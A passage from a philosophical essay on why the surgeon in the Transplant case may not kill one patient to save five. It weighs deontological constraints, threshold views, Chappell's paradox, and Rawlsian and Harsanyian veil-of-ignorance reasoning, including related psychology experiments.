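Double effect gives a different reason for separating Switch from Transplant. The bystander foresees the workman's death but doesn't need it to save the five, while the surgeon intends to cut up the young man. On the usual reading, the doctrine forbids turning the trolley in Loop, where the plan fails unless the trolley hits the workman. A serious fault is that it would also let Foot's hospital make the gas. Another difficulty is that it makes permissibility depend on the bystander's private motives. Suppose he hates the workman and turns the trolley to kill him, knowing this will also save the five. On the version that judges acts by the agent's intentions, he acts impermissibly, although a kinder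 person could have thrown the same switch with the same results and done nothing wrong.

Some deontologists avoid this difficulty by starting from the victim. They hold that each of us has a right not to have our body, labour or talents used without our consent. On this view, the hateful bystander may turn the trolley, because the five would survive even if nobody were on the side track. His hatred affects only how much we should blame him. In Loop he may not turn it, whatever his motives. But this right covers too little. A person who kills out of spite, or for no purpose at all, uses nobody, and the staff who make the gas do not use the patient next door. As the Stanford entry points out, defenders of the right have to add rules justified by their consequences to condemn ordinary murder.

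Thomson's 1985 account also appealed to rights. An unqualified right not to be killed would protect the workman on the side track as well as the young man, so she looked at how each agent brings about the death. The bystander redirects a threat from five people to one by acting on the trolley. The surgeon and the person on the bridge have to act on the victim, by cutting or shoving him, which infringes his rights whatever happens next. The table compares the results.

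| Explanation | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative duties are stricter than positive ones | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Redirecting a threat is not causing a death | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Double effect | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A right against being used | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Thomson in 1985 | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |

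On all five explanations the surgeon acts wrongly, and none of them requires denying that five deaths are worse than one. They differ about the bystander. The second and the last match the common verdicts exactly, but judgements about Loop shift with the order in which people read the cases. I would therefore give more weight to the hospital gas case, which counts against double effect and the right against being used. Thomson's account leaves open why it should matter that the bystander touched only the trolley, since the workman dies just as surely as the man on the bridge.

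### Side constraints and inviolability

Robert Nozick gave constraints their best-known formulation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Portmore explains in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* that if we treated avoiding killing as a goal, we would have a reason to kill once if that prevented two killings. Nozick instead treated it as a side constraint, which limits the means we may use to pursue any goal, including that of reducing the number of killings.

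Nozick's reason was that nobody may be sacrificed or used for other people's ends without consent. "Sacrificed" and "used" lead to different verdicts in Switch, because the bystander sacrifices the workman but does not use him. If we emphasise using, Nozick's principle gives the same results as the right against being used, but if we emphasise sacrifice, it forbids all four killings, as Foot's principle does.

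The principle rests on the separateness of persons. Nozick argued that when we use one person to benefit others, he loses and they gain, and there is no larger social being whose gains make up for his loss. The critics have a point that this can easily sound like an argument against ever adding up lives. If the surgeon may not kill because nobody suffers the five deaths together, it is hard to see why the doctor with the scarce drug should care that there are five patients.

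Portmore's version of the idea shows one way to limit it. He imagines giving a man called Juan a severe ten-minute headache to spare five other people mild headaches of the same length. Juan threatens no one, and none of the five would suffer anything as bad as his headache, so he can reasonably refuse to be used. He could not reasonably refuse if the five would otherwise die. The young man in Transplant can refuse because he would lose his life and no single patient stands to lose more.

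Portmore makes this comparison one person at a time, but only to decide whether we may use somebody. The bystander in Switch uses nobody and can still count lives. So a theory might limit aggregation within its constraint but not outside it. This is a much weaker limit than the critics claim, and Foot's account doesn't need it, because it requires only that one duty be stricter than another.

Kamm calls the protection that constraints give us inviolability. We are inviolable to the extent that others may not harm us for the sake of a greater good, and inviolability comes in degrees. As Portmore explains, a being whom nobody may kill even in self-defence would be more inviolable than we are. A person whom others may kill only to save at least 1,000 lives is more inviolable than one whom they may kill to save 999. Inviolability is therefore easy to reconcile with the common verdicts, since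 we can suppose that our status rules out the killings in Footbridge and Transplant but allows those in Switch and Loop. But it is just as easy to reconcile with other verdicts, so it explains why there should be a constraint at all better than it shows which killings the constraint covers.

### The paradox of deontology

Constraints are hardest to defend when the five people will die by murder. Suppose five murderers are each about to kill someone, and an agent can stop them all only by killing a sixth innocent person. A constraint on killing would forbid this. But if killing is so terrible, it seems that we should want as little of it as possible. This is the paradox of deontology. Nozick called the rival policy of minimising rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights".

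Many deontologists answer that constraints are agent-relative, meaning they give each of us a different aim. I should see to it that I do not kill, and you should see to it that you do not. Rawling compares constraints to the duties of parents, who should look after their own children even if neglecting them would increase the total amount of parental care. Critics find this self-absorbed and ask why my not killing anyone should matter more than five lives. The comparison with parents does not quite answer them, because a mother has a special tie to her child, while the agent has none to the person who would be killed.

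Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Civic Trust*, offers a reason that does not depend on such ties. In his sense, we have civic trust in other people when we are unafraid to mix with them and rely on their goodwill, rather than on secrecy or force, to keep them from using what they know about us to harm us. People deserve such trust only if they observe constraints. If a surgeon would kill a patient with a suitable blood type to save others, having that blood type puts the patient in danger. Police officers who chase a violent criminal at high speed also put bystanders at risk, but Preston-Roedder thinks they can still deserve trust, as long as the risk is proportionate to the good they expect to do.

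This differs from the utilitarian worry that a scandal would frighten patients away. A surgeon who kills in secret frightens nobody, but he does not deserve the trust that the young man showed by coming in for a check-up. The account may also explain why the bystander in Switch is less alarming, since he does not exploit anything he knows about the workman. Preston-Roedder bases the account on the assumption that people may sometimes pursue their own aims instead of the greater good, and he expects some act consequentialists to reject that assumption.

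Kamm argues that if the agent may kill the sixth person to prevent five killings, then no one, including the five, has the status of a person whom others may not kill for the greater good. Murderers violate that status, but a permission to kill the sixth person would mean that no one had it. I find this the most illuminating reply, because it explains how respect for the five could be a reason not to kill on their behalf. But a critic can describe a rival status, that of someone whose life others must save by any means necessary, and the five might well prefer it. It would also be wishful thinking to conclude that we are inviolable just because that would be good.

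A deontologist can also reply that wrongs done to different people do not add up, because nobody suffers them all, and so five murders are not worse than one. The Stanford entry considers this reply to have a serious drawback. If wrongs to different people do not add up for that reason, neither do harms, and it is no longer better to turn the trolley in Switch. Resolving the paradox this way therefore puts a deontologist in the bottom row of the first table, whereas appealing to agent-relative aims, trust or status does not.

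### Chappell's argument

Bruns (2021) distinguishes several readings of the paradox by whether it concerns what agents should care about, aim at, prefer or value. Richard Yetter Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, developed the version about preference into what he calls a new paradox. His blog post *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) sets out the steps. As before, five murderers are about to kill five people, and there are four possible outcomes.

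- Five Killings: the agent does nothing, and the murderers kill their victims.
- One Killing to Prevent Five: the agent kills a sixth person, which stops the five murders.
- Failed Prevention: the agent kills the sixth person for the same reason, but the five murders happen anyway.
- Six Killings: the agent kills the sixth person for fun, and the five murders happen too.

V stands for how desirable an outcome is, all things considered, and m for the difference that one additional ordinary murder makes. Chappell argues that deontologists must accept all of the following.

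1. V(Five Killings) > V(One Killing to Prevent Five)
2. V(One Killing to Prevent Five) − V(Failed Prevention) > m
3. V(Failed Prevention) ≥ V(Six Killings)
4. V(Five Killings) − V(Six Killings) = m

The first line follows from the constraint, if we should prefer that people not act wrongly. The second is true because Failed Prevention contains everything bad about One Killing to Prevent Five, plus five more murders. The third is true because killing someone in the hope of saving others is surely no worse than killing for fun. The fourth states how the two outcomes differ. Together, the first three imply that the gap between Five Killings and Six Killings is greater than m, which contradicts the fourth.

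Suppose each ordinary murder counts as −1, so Five Killings scores −5 and Six Killings scores −6. Failed Prevention then scores at least −6. One Killing to Prevent Five has to be more than one point better than Failed Prevention, so it scores above −5 and ranks above Five Killings. A deontologist who ranks Five Killings higher has to say that once the agent has killed the sixth person, it matters very little whether the other five live. Chappell concludes that believing in constraints is incompatible with taking killing seriously.

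Kieran Setiya, who accepts constraints, had defended something close to this. On Setiya's view, when the only way to save people from murder is to kill an innocent person, the damage is in a sense already done, so One Killing to Prevent Five begins as badly as Five Killings and then gets worse. Chappell replies that if the damage is done as soon as the murderers threaten their victims, then little is gained by saving the victims, and that this is hard to believe. I think Chappell is right. Anyone watching would hope desperately that the murders fail, however much they condemned what the agent had just done.

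A deontologist could instead reject the first line and say that the agent should not want to kill, but that perhaps bystanders may hope he does. Setiya cannot take this route. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) reports his view that when we should not harm one person to benefit others, we should not want other people to do it either. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Chappell mocks those who take this route. He imagines a deontologist called Ard standing beside the footbridge and shouting "Push!" The man on the bridge tells Ard to do it himself. Ard says that he mustn't, because it would be wrong. The man replies that it would be wrong for him too, and Ard answers that this is no concern of his.

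Ard is ridiculous, but a more sensible bystander would not cheer. A reader of the post suggested that this bystander could be appalled at the five murderers without being at all disappointed in the agent who refused to kill. The reader also described six would-be killers, all acting for fun, where the sixth's success would make the other five fail. It seems natural to prefer that only the sixth succeeds, even though we want nobody to kill anybody. Chappell accepted that one could take the first view, but admitted he did not immediately see how to reconcile the second case with his view of what deontologists should say about others.

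In a comment on an earlier version, *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), another reader distinguished preferring that something happen from preferring to do it, and thought that only the second preference guides a deontologist's choices. Chappell replies that a constraint matters much less if everyone else ought to hope that the agent breaks it.

A deontologist can also keep the first line. Chappell's proof places all four outcomes on one scale, but our reasons may change as events unfold. While the sixth person is alive, we owe it to that person not to wish for the killing. Once the agent has killed, our wishes can no longer honour that claim, and we can hope without reservation that the murders fail. A deontologist who says this can have the right attitude at each moment, but must give up a single ranking of the outcomes. Those who think of preferences as a measure of value will be reluctant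 to do that.

The argument has less force against the verdict on Transplant, because the five patients there die of organ failure. Suppose we count each death from disease as −1 and a murder as −6. Letting the five die scores −5, and killing the young man to save them scores −6. If the operation fails, the total is −11, which is far worse, and killing him for fun while the five die also scores −11. These scores fit all of Chappell's comparisons. But this solution requires one murder to be worse than five deaths from disease. That seems to imply that a police officer who could either prevent one murder or pull five drowning people out of a river should prevent the murder, and few people would agree.

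Chappell (2026) has since put the challenge more broadly in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, claiming that either consequentialism is correct or morality is something well-meaning people should regret and work together to replace. Believers in constraints could reply that the young man would not regret it. Their position is less comfortable when far more than five lives are at stake.

### How many lives are enough

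Suppose a million people will die unless someone kills one innocent person. Absolutists still refuse to kill, in the spirit of a saying Kant endorsed, that we should do justice though the world perish. Many deontologists, including the American legal philosopher Michael Moore, cannot accept this and adopt a threshold instead. According to Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore holds that one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that one may, and perhaps must, if the number is large enough.

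A threshold can be the same for every constraint, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. Philosophers can also write it into the constraint itself. Portmore gives the example of an absolute prohibition on killing an innocent person to save fewer than 1,000 others, and extends it to risk by multiplying the 1,000 by the probability of killing. Someone who takes a one in two chance of killing a bystander therefore has to save at least 500 people. Under this rule, the woman in his example may not spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a one in two chance of killing one.

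Alexander thinks that no such number is defensible. His own examples concern torture and a threshold of 100 lives, but the same reasoning applies to killing with a threshold of 1,000. Suppose 999 people have a fatal infection, and doctors can cure them all only by killing one healthy person. Since 999 is below the threshold, the doctors must let them all die. But if one more person catches the infection, the doctors may kill the healthy person and save all 1,000 patients, so the extra case reduces the number of deaths from 999 to one.

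Worse, it now seems that the doctors would benefit everyone except the healthy person by infecting someone. In Alexander's version, a terrorist holds 99 hostages and has hidden a bomb. The police trick a disabled man into moving his wheelchair close to the bomb, which brings the number in danger to 100. They are then permitted to torture the terrorist's innocent mother until he reveals the bomb's location, and everyone survives. The man they tricked might even be better off, because the explosion could have injured him where he was before.

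Alexander also reverses the example. With 100 hostages in danger, the police begin the torture, and the terrorist reveals where one hostage is. The 99 still at risk are too few to justify continuing, so the police have to stop, and they die. Since those 99 served only to justify the torture, the police have in effect tortured an innocent woman to save one life, which the constraint was supposed to rule out.

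A threshold deontologist can answer the trick by not counting anyone the police endangered in order to reach the threshold. Cook, whose Arizona State University thesis defends thresholds, agrees with Alexander that people who endanger themselves should not count either, since otherwise a crowd of volunteers could make torture permissible. Without this wider exclusion, the police could torture the woman if the man in the wheelchair endangered himself at their request, but not if they tricked him into it. Neither rule helps with the infection, however, because the thousandth patient falls ill by chance.

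We could explain that case by thinking of the constraint as a weight on a pair of scales. Each threatened death adds a little to the other side until the scales tip. The thousandth patient is no more important than the other 999, who counted all along. I think this is the right reply to the complaint that one person cannot make so much difference, but it makes threshold deontology look rather like consequentialism with an extra penalty for killing. The Stanford entry suggests that the two may give the same verdicts in every case if the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong.

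The weighing picture also doesn't explain why the threshold falls at a particular number. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, sums up Alexander's worry as the suspicion that thresholds are arbitrary additions, made in desperation to protect a theory from counterexamples. Cook tries to soften this worry by treating a threshold as a range. If the range were, say, 500 to 1,000 lives, killing would be wrong below it, optional within it and obligatory above it. This fits the way most of us become unsure as the numbers rise, but it leaves two boundaries to justify.

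Cook would find the thresholds by averaging the considered judgements of people in each culture. We have little evidence of that kind, partly because researchers have concentrated on cases in which one person would certainly be killed and five would certainly be saved. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, think this focus has oversimplified our picture of moral psychology. More evidence would not persuade Alexander, who has said that even if almost everyone's intuitions favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why they should settle the matter. I agree that an average can show where people begin to hesitate but not why the killing becomes right there. Still, five lives and a million may differ morally even if no exact number marks the threshold, just as some people are tall even though no exact height marks where tallness begins.

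The critics' strongest argument is about which harms count toward the threshold. Suppose a death is as bad as N mild headaches. If preventing 1,000 deaths can justify killing someone, and harms simply add up, then so can preventing 1,000 × N headaches. If N is a billion, that is a trillion headaches. Raising N does not help, because for any finite N, some number of headaches would be enough. Most people who accept a threshold think no number of headaches could justify killing the young man, so they have to deny that headaches add up in the ordinary way.

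The philosopher Samantha Brennan, whose 1995 account Cook discusses, accepts this consequence. She thinks we may infringe someone's right only if the total benefit to others is large enough, and she restricts which benefits count toward that total. Each beneficiary must have some minimum at stake, which excludes headaches, and at least one of them must have as much at stake as the victim.

Cook finds both restrictions too strong. If killing one person would prevent 100 murders and also a million headaches, the headaches are surely some further reason to do it, even if a weak one. The requirement that one beneficiary match the victim has stranger results. Suppose a million people will each lose a thumb unless we remove one person's arm. Brennan's rule forbids this, since losing an arm is worse than losing a thumb. But if one more person would also lose an arm, the million thumbs can count.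 Other limits may avoid these results and need separate treatment, but Brennan's difficulties show that a limit is hard to design.

So deontologists need a limit on aggregation if they accept a threshold and think that headaches could never reach it. Absolutists don't need one, because they think no total justifies the killing, and neither do those who are willing to say that a trillion headaches would be enough. The same problem arises in cases that don't involve killing. A doctor who must choose between saving one life and curing a vast number of headaches kills nobody either way, but she still has to decide whether the headaches add up. A limit that excludes headaches also doesn't protect the young man, because the deaths of the surgeon's five patients still count. He is protected because five deaths fall short of the threshold.

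## What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance

Defenders of constraints struggle to explain why the young man in Transplant has a status that forbids the surgeon to kill him. The American philosopher John Rawls thought a theory of justice could explain this. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that each person has "an inviolability founded on justice", which even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. He proposed to find the principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if none of them knew their own place in society. But someone who does not know whether he is the healthy young man or one of the five patients seems to have every reason to want the surgeon to operate.

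### The separateness of persons

Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A sensible person will accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and utilitarians recommend the same policy to society as a whole. But when the loss and the gain fall on different people, the person who loses is not compensated. In *One-by-One*, a doctoral thesis on this idea, Steuwer (2020) illustrates the difference with a family. A child has a painful disability, and the only treatment requires a move to the city, where the child will lose friends and the pleasures of the countryside. The parents may move if the treatment does the child more good than harm. Now suppose there are two children, and the burdens of moving fall on the one who is not disabled. The parents can no longer settle the matter by subtracting the losses from the gains, because they fall on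 different children.

Rawls traced the utilitarian's mistake to the idea of an impartial spectator, who sympathises equally with everyone's desires and approves whatever satisfies them best overall. Steuwer explains that this spectator treats many separate lives as though they were stages of one very long life. The Welsh philosopher Richard Price had made the same complaint in 1758, when he asked how a believer in general happiness could distinguish between giving one being more enjoyment than suffering and making a great number of people totally miserable so that a greater number could be happy.

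Utilitarians can reply that they never treated humanity as a single giant person. Everyone needs some way to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and the right way might be the one we use within a single life. Steuwer finds this reply in Chappell's work and accepts that the objection needs more support than the fact that people are distinct.

The objection also does not clearly favour either side in Transplant, since the five patients are separate persons too. The writer C. S. Lewis argued in 1940 that if two people have equally bad toothaches, nobody suffers twice as much, and concluded that the most one person can suffer is all the suffering there can ever be. If we take the separateness of persons that far, the surgeon's two options are equally bad, which does not protect the young man.

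Steuwer therefore divides the idea into two requirements. The first, about how we justify a moral principle, rules out arguments that merge different people's points of view into one. The second, about what the principle tells us to do, rules out principles that treat trade-offs between people exactly like trade-offs within one person's life. Rawls hoped to satisfy both by replacing the spectator with an agreement.

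### Rawls's agreement

Rawls called the imaginary situation in which people reach this agreement the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties as standing behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about psychology, economics and the natural sciences, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or aims in life. They receive a list of the main conceptions of justice, including utilitarianism, and choose the one that best protects their interests. None can rig the principles in their own favour, because none knows what would favour them. Earlier social contracts lacked this safeguard. The parties to John Locke's, for example, know how much property they own, and Rawls thought this was why they could deny the vote to everyone without enough of it.

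Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic rights and liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, a condition he called the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so a society may not trade away anyone's basic liberties to make others richer.

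The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s and reached a utilitarian conclusion. His chooser also does not know who they will be, but assumes an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's circumstances and preferences. Harsanyi argued that a rational chooser in that position would pick whatever gives the highest expected welfare. Because every place is equally likely, this is the same as the highest average welfare.

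### The six people in Transplant

We can now put the young man and the five patients behind the veil and ask them to decide, before they learn who is who, what the surgeon should do.

| | If the surgeon operates | If the surgeon refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The healthy person | Dies | Lives |
| Each of the five patients | Lives | Dies |
| Chance of dying, at equal odds | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 |
| Worst thing that can happen to a chooser | Death | Death |

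If we give survival a value of 1 and death a value of 0, the operation has an expected value of 5/6 and refusing has one of 1/6. Harsanyi's chooser therefore wants the surgeon to operate. All six people, including the one the surgeon will kill, face the same odds and so make the same choice.

This result is hard to avoid once we grant the equal odds. A familiar criticism of Harsanyi is that his measure of utility mixes up how good an outcome is for someone with how much that person dislikes risk. Steuwer thinks the criticism is sound, but it makes no difference here. The chooser either lives or dies, and cautious and reckless people alike prefer the better chance of living. Even if dying at a surgeon's hands is worse than dying of organ failure, it would have to be more than five times as bad before a self-interested chooser with equal odds voted against the operation.

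The odds are also the same in Switch, Loop and Footbridge. In a treatment of the trolley problem that first appeared in 1992, Rosenberg looks for a principle that would both explain why almost everyone accepts turning the trolley but rejects the transplant, and justify the distinction. Equal-probability reasoning does neither, because it supports both killings. It implies that people who condemn the surgeon are mistaken.

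Contractarians, who base morality on agreements that would be in each party's interest, could try to meet the standard by letting the parties know more. A young man who knew he was healthy would veto the operation. But the workman in Switch would veto turning the trolley if he knew he was on the side track. To treat the two cases differently, a contractarian would have to let the young man know about his health but not let the workman know his position. The reason for doing so could not already assume the verdicts in the two cases.

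Rawls argued that the parties, unlike Harsanyi's chooser, would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought this cautious rule suited them because they are settling the terms of their whole lives and cannot change their minds later. Parties using maximin would choose a society without slaves over one with slaves, however rich the slave owners would be.

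In Transplant, maximin gives a tie, because somebody dies whatever the surgeon does. Leximin, an extension of maximin, would break the tie by comparing the second-worst positions, then the third-worst, and so on. If death counts as 0 and survival as 1, the six positions from worst to best are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 if the surgeon operates and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 if he refuses. The second-worst-off person lives in the first case and dies in the second, so leximin favours the operation.

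We could also break the tie by denying that the two deaths are equally bad. If people behind the veil assume they are equally likely to be anyone involved, only a very large difference between the deaths would matter. Under maximin, the smallest difference decides, so the surgeon must refuse if death on the operating table is slightly worse, and must operate if organ failure is slightly more painful, even if killing the young man would save only one patient. But most people's reasons for thinking the killing is wrong have nothing to do with which death is worse.

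### What else Rawls could say

Rawls denied that the parties may assume equal odds. His veil hides all information about probabilities, and he defended this partly on moral grounds. As Steuwer notes, he appealed to the parties' self-respect, the stability of the society they would create, and what he called the strains of commitment. The parties have to choose principles they could honestly live by in whatever position they end up in, and nobody should agree to a gamble if they could not bear the result of losing it.

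If choosers do not know the odds, Harsanyi's argument for the operation fails, but this does not give them an argument against it. Let p be a chooser's probability of being the healthy person. The chooser's chance of surviving is 1 − p if the surgeon operates and p if he refuses, so the operation gives the better chance whenever p is less than one half. A chooser who has no idea what p is cannot use this calculation to reach either verdict.

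An appeal to the strains of commitment is more promising. It would be extremely hard for the young man to lie down on the operating table because of an agreement he would have made behind a veil. It would also be hard for the five patients to accept death when the organs that could save them are in the next room. But they would only have to refrain from seizing what they need, whereas he would have to submit to being killed or let others force him. This difference is real, but it is roughly Foot's distinction between injuring and failing to aid, which would not matter to a chooser who cared only about surviving.

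The basic liberties give Rawls his clearest answer. In 1971 he listed freedom of the person among them but said little about what it covered. He revised his account of liberty after the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised it in 1973, and in the revised edition freedom of the person includes freedom from physical assault and dismemberment. Transplant involves both. Under the priority of liberty, society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty itself. The five patients are not losing a liberty in this sense, because they are dying of a disease and nobody is assaulting them.

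This protection does not depend on the difference principle or on maximin as a rule for dividing goods. In his preface to the revised edition, Rawls wrote that the arguments for the equal basic liberties are at first glance much stronger than those for the difference principle, and that he would now present the two separately. He added that his theory would achieve its main aim even if the parties chose a mixed conception, which maximises average utility only within limits set by the basic liberties and fair opportunity. A society governed by the mixed conception could not kill the young man either.

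The parties have to choose the priority of liberty, and they might choose it with an exception for transplants. Rawls's later explanation of the liberties does not clearly rule this out. He held that the liberties secure the conditions in which citizens can develop and use two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Since the dead can use neither power, someone who wanted above all to keep both, and who thought that five of the six people they might turn out to be were dying patients, would have a reason to accept the exception.

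Rawls avoids the problem partly by simplifying. In the same preface he describes the goods that the parties care about as what people need as "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", which leaves out anyone whose organs are failing. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in newborn intensive care, points out that Rawls also did not use the veil to decide who should receive medical care. So the parties secure bodily integrity easily, but without having considered the one situation in which they might die because of it.

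### Does the basic structure include a surgeon?

Rawls also limited his principles to what he called the basic structure of society, which consists of its political constitution, its economic system and the family. An individual surgeon's decision is not part of that structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls started with these institutions because social cooperation depends on them and because they deeply influence people's characters and prospects.

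Harsanyi attacked maximin with a medical example of his own. Two people have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one of them. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months at most. Maximin seems to favour the cancer patient, who is worse off, and Harsanyi thought this absurd. Rawls had already said, in a 1974 article, that maximin was not meant for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Steuwer finds this restriction well motivated by Rawls's view that justice is a virtue of social institutions. But if maximin does not apply to a doctor distributing an antibiotic, it also gives no verdict on what a surgeon should do about the young man.

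Even with this restriction, Rawls's principles settle part of the question, because the law belongs to the basic structure. A constitution that let surgeons kill patients for their organs would violate the first principle, and so would a national scheme like Harris's survival lottery. A surgeon who killed a patient for organs in a just society would therefore be breaking a just law, and Rawls thought that individuals have a natural duty to support just institutions. That duty gives the surgeon a reason to refuse, but hardly the main one, since killing the young man would also be wrong in a country whose laws allowed it or on an island with no laws.

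Rawls did recognise duties that would apply on the island. He called them natural duties because we owe them to people whatever institutions we share, and he thought the parties in the original position would choose them too. They include a duty not to injure others and a duty to help people in need when we can do so without excessive cost to ourselves. In Transplant these two duties conflict. Rawls remarked that negative duties plausibly have more weight than positive ones, which is Foot's explanation of the case, but he did not pursue the question. A follower of Rawls could ask the parties how strict the duty not to injure should be when injuring one person would save five, but they would then face the same choice as in the table of six positions. Rawls's theory thus rules out the legal permission to kill, but it does not derive the wrongness of the killing itself.

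### When a veil keeps people separate

Steuwer argues that Rawls's veil has a deeper fault because it repeats the spectator's mistake. The veil removes everything that would distinguish the parties, so they all reason in the same way, and Rawls himself said that we could view the choice as that of one person selected at random. Everyone's life becomes a possible future for this person. The same happens in Harsanyi's version, where the chooser is like a patient with temporary amnesia who gives equal odds to being each member of society and plans for all their lives as a single uncertain future.

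The philosopher Thomas Nagel explained that Harsanyi's method wrongly treats a terrible life that someone will actually lead as bad luck that might not occur. It might be rational to accept a small risk of slavery for a good chance of great luxury, because the slavery may never happen. But when we choose a social system with a few slaves and many rich people, somebody is certain to be a slave. Similarly, in Transplant, the chooser accepts a one in six risk of death, but the young man is certain to be killed by the surgeon.

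Nagel's point is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but not yet a reason to refuse the operation. If the surgeon sends the young man home, five people will die, as certainly as he would have died in the operation. On Nagel's argument, we can't describe either choice as a gamble, so we still have to compare one actual death with five.

Steuwer thinks a veil can respect the separateness of persons if it meets three conditions. It must leave the people behind it distinguishable. Their self-interested choice must not justify the principles, although it may help to work out what an independently justified principle requires. And the veil must not be used to divide up people's talents and powers as if everyone owned them in common. Equal-probability reasoning about Transplant fails all three conditions, because its six choosers are interchangeable, it appeals only to their interest in surviving,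 and it treats a healthy heart, two lungs and two kidneys as common property.

Steuwer prefers the veil designed by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. People behind it know their own personalities and ambitions but not their risk of bad luck, such as a disability, and Dworkin asks how much insurance they would buy against it. Their answers indicate how much a fair society should transfer to the unlucky. Dworkin insisted that such transfers must not include people's physical or mental powers, even if technology could move these from one person to another. Organ transplants are transfers of this kind, so a society could use the insurance model to decide how much to spend on dialysis but not whose kidneys to take.

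Dworkin gave no reason for this limit, but Steuwer supplies one by appealing to the separateness of persons. The limit would protect the young man, but Dworkin imposes it before anyone goes behind the veil, so it does not come from what people choose there. Steuwer also defends the constraint on killing without using a veil, by appealing to the moral relation between an agent and the possible victim. Critics are therefore right that contractualists have no good argument against the surgeon if they ask only what self-interested people would choose behind a veil. Scanlon's contractualism has no veil, so this criticism does not apply to it.

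### Experiments with the veil

Psychologists have tested what ordinary people choose when they reason in Harsanyi's way. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reported seven experiments with 6,261 participants. The researchers preregistered four of the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The dilemmas included Footbridge, a medical case, a choice between charities with a real donation, and a policy for self-driving cars.

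In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) use Footbridge to explain the method's two stages. One group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people. The researchers asked them what they would want for purely selfish reasons, given a five in six chance of living if the agent pushes and a one in six chance if he does not. The group then read the ordinary version, without a veil, and judged whether pushing was acceptable. A control group read only the ordinary version. The first group was more likely to approve of pushing, and judgments in the other dilemmas shifted similarly towards the greater good.

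The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's positions as well as impartiality, so any of these might have caused the shift. To separate them, the researchers gave 735 people a case in which a self-driving car can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, and the other a nine in ten chance. Both groups did similar arithmetic and considered the same positions, but only the first imagined an equal chance of being each person. Afterwards, the first group was more favourable than the second to cars that minimise deaths.

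This control does not rule out the possibility that people were trying to be consistent. The reversed odds give a selfish person a reason to protect the passenger, and the second group may have carried that answer over into their moral judgement, just as the first group carried over theirs. The groups would then differ because people stick to their earlier answers, whether or not they gave them impartially.

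The same research team repeated the procedure in two studies during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 414 and then 1,276 participants. In the scenario, a hospital has one ventilator left, and a 65-year-old patient arrives moments before a 25-year-old. Either would live to 80 if saved, so the choice is between 15 more years of life and 55. Participants who first imagined an equal chance of being either patient were more willing to give the ventilator to the younger one, and the change was largest among older participants, who otherwise tended to oppose this. The veil seems to have reduced older participants' bias in their own favour, as Rawls intended. But this is a Rescue case and involves no killing.

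In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, a different team, Bruno et al. (2023), compared a veil modelled on Rawls's with one modelled on Harsanyi's in dilemmas about self-driving cars. They also found that reasoning behind a veil affects moral judgement, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received the information. This result calls for the same caution as the verdicts on Switch and Loop, which order effects also made less reliable as evidence.

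People behind a veil of ignorance sometimes prefer helping the worst-off to producing the largest total. In the 2023 paper *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group, some of whom were better placed than others. According to the abstract reposted by Ethical Psychology (2023), which covers five studies with 2,508 people, participants who did not know their own position wanted the assistant to give priority to the worst-off more often than those who did. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain this difference, and participants behind the veil were more likely to mention fairness when explaining their choice.

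These findings are compatible with those on Footbridge. When some people start out worse off than others, many people choose a principle that improves the worst position. In Footbridge and Transplant, the worst position is death on either option, so concern for the worst-off gives no reason to refuse to kill, and the obvious thing left to compare is the number of survivors. The Footbridge experiments therefore cannot show whether people behind a veil are utilitarians or would use maximin wherever it distinguished between the options.

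Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their results support consequentialist ethics. This follows only if reasoning behind the veil improves moral judgement. A paper whose abstract Ethical Psychology also reposted argues more generally that people's choices behind a veil are evidence for a moral view only if the veil is effective and robust. An effective veil would have to remove bias without removing anything that matters morally.

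The exercise may fail this test in Footbridge. It tells participants to consider only their own survival, so nothing prompts them to ask whether the agent may use the man on the bridge, or whether the man has consented. Some may later approve of pushing because they have overcome a prejudice, and others because the exercise drew their attention away from the man's objection. Researchers could check this by adding a third group, who would imagine being each of the six people in turn and write down what that person could say against the agent's choice. If these participants also became more willing to push, it would be harder to attribute the result to the selfish question about one's own odds of survival.

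## Scanlon's test and the duty to save the greater number

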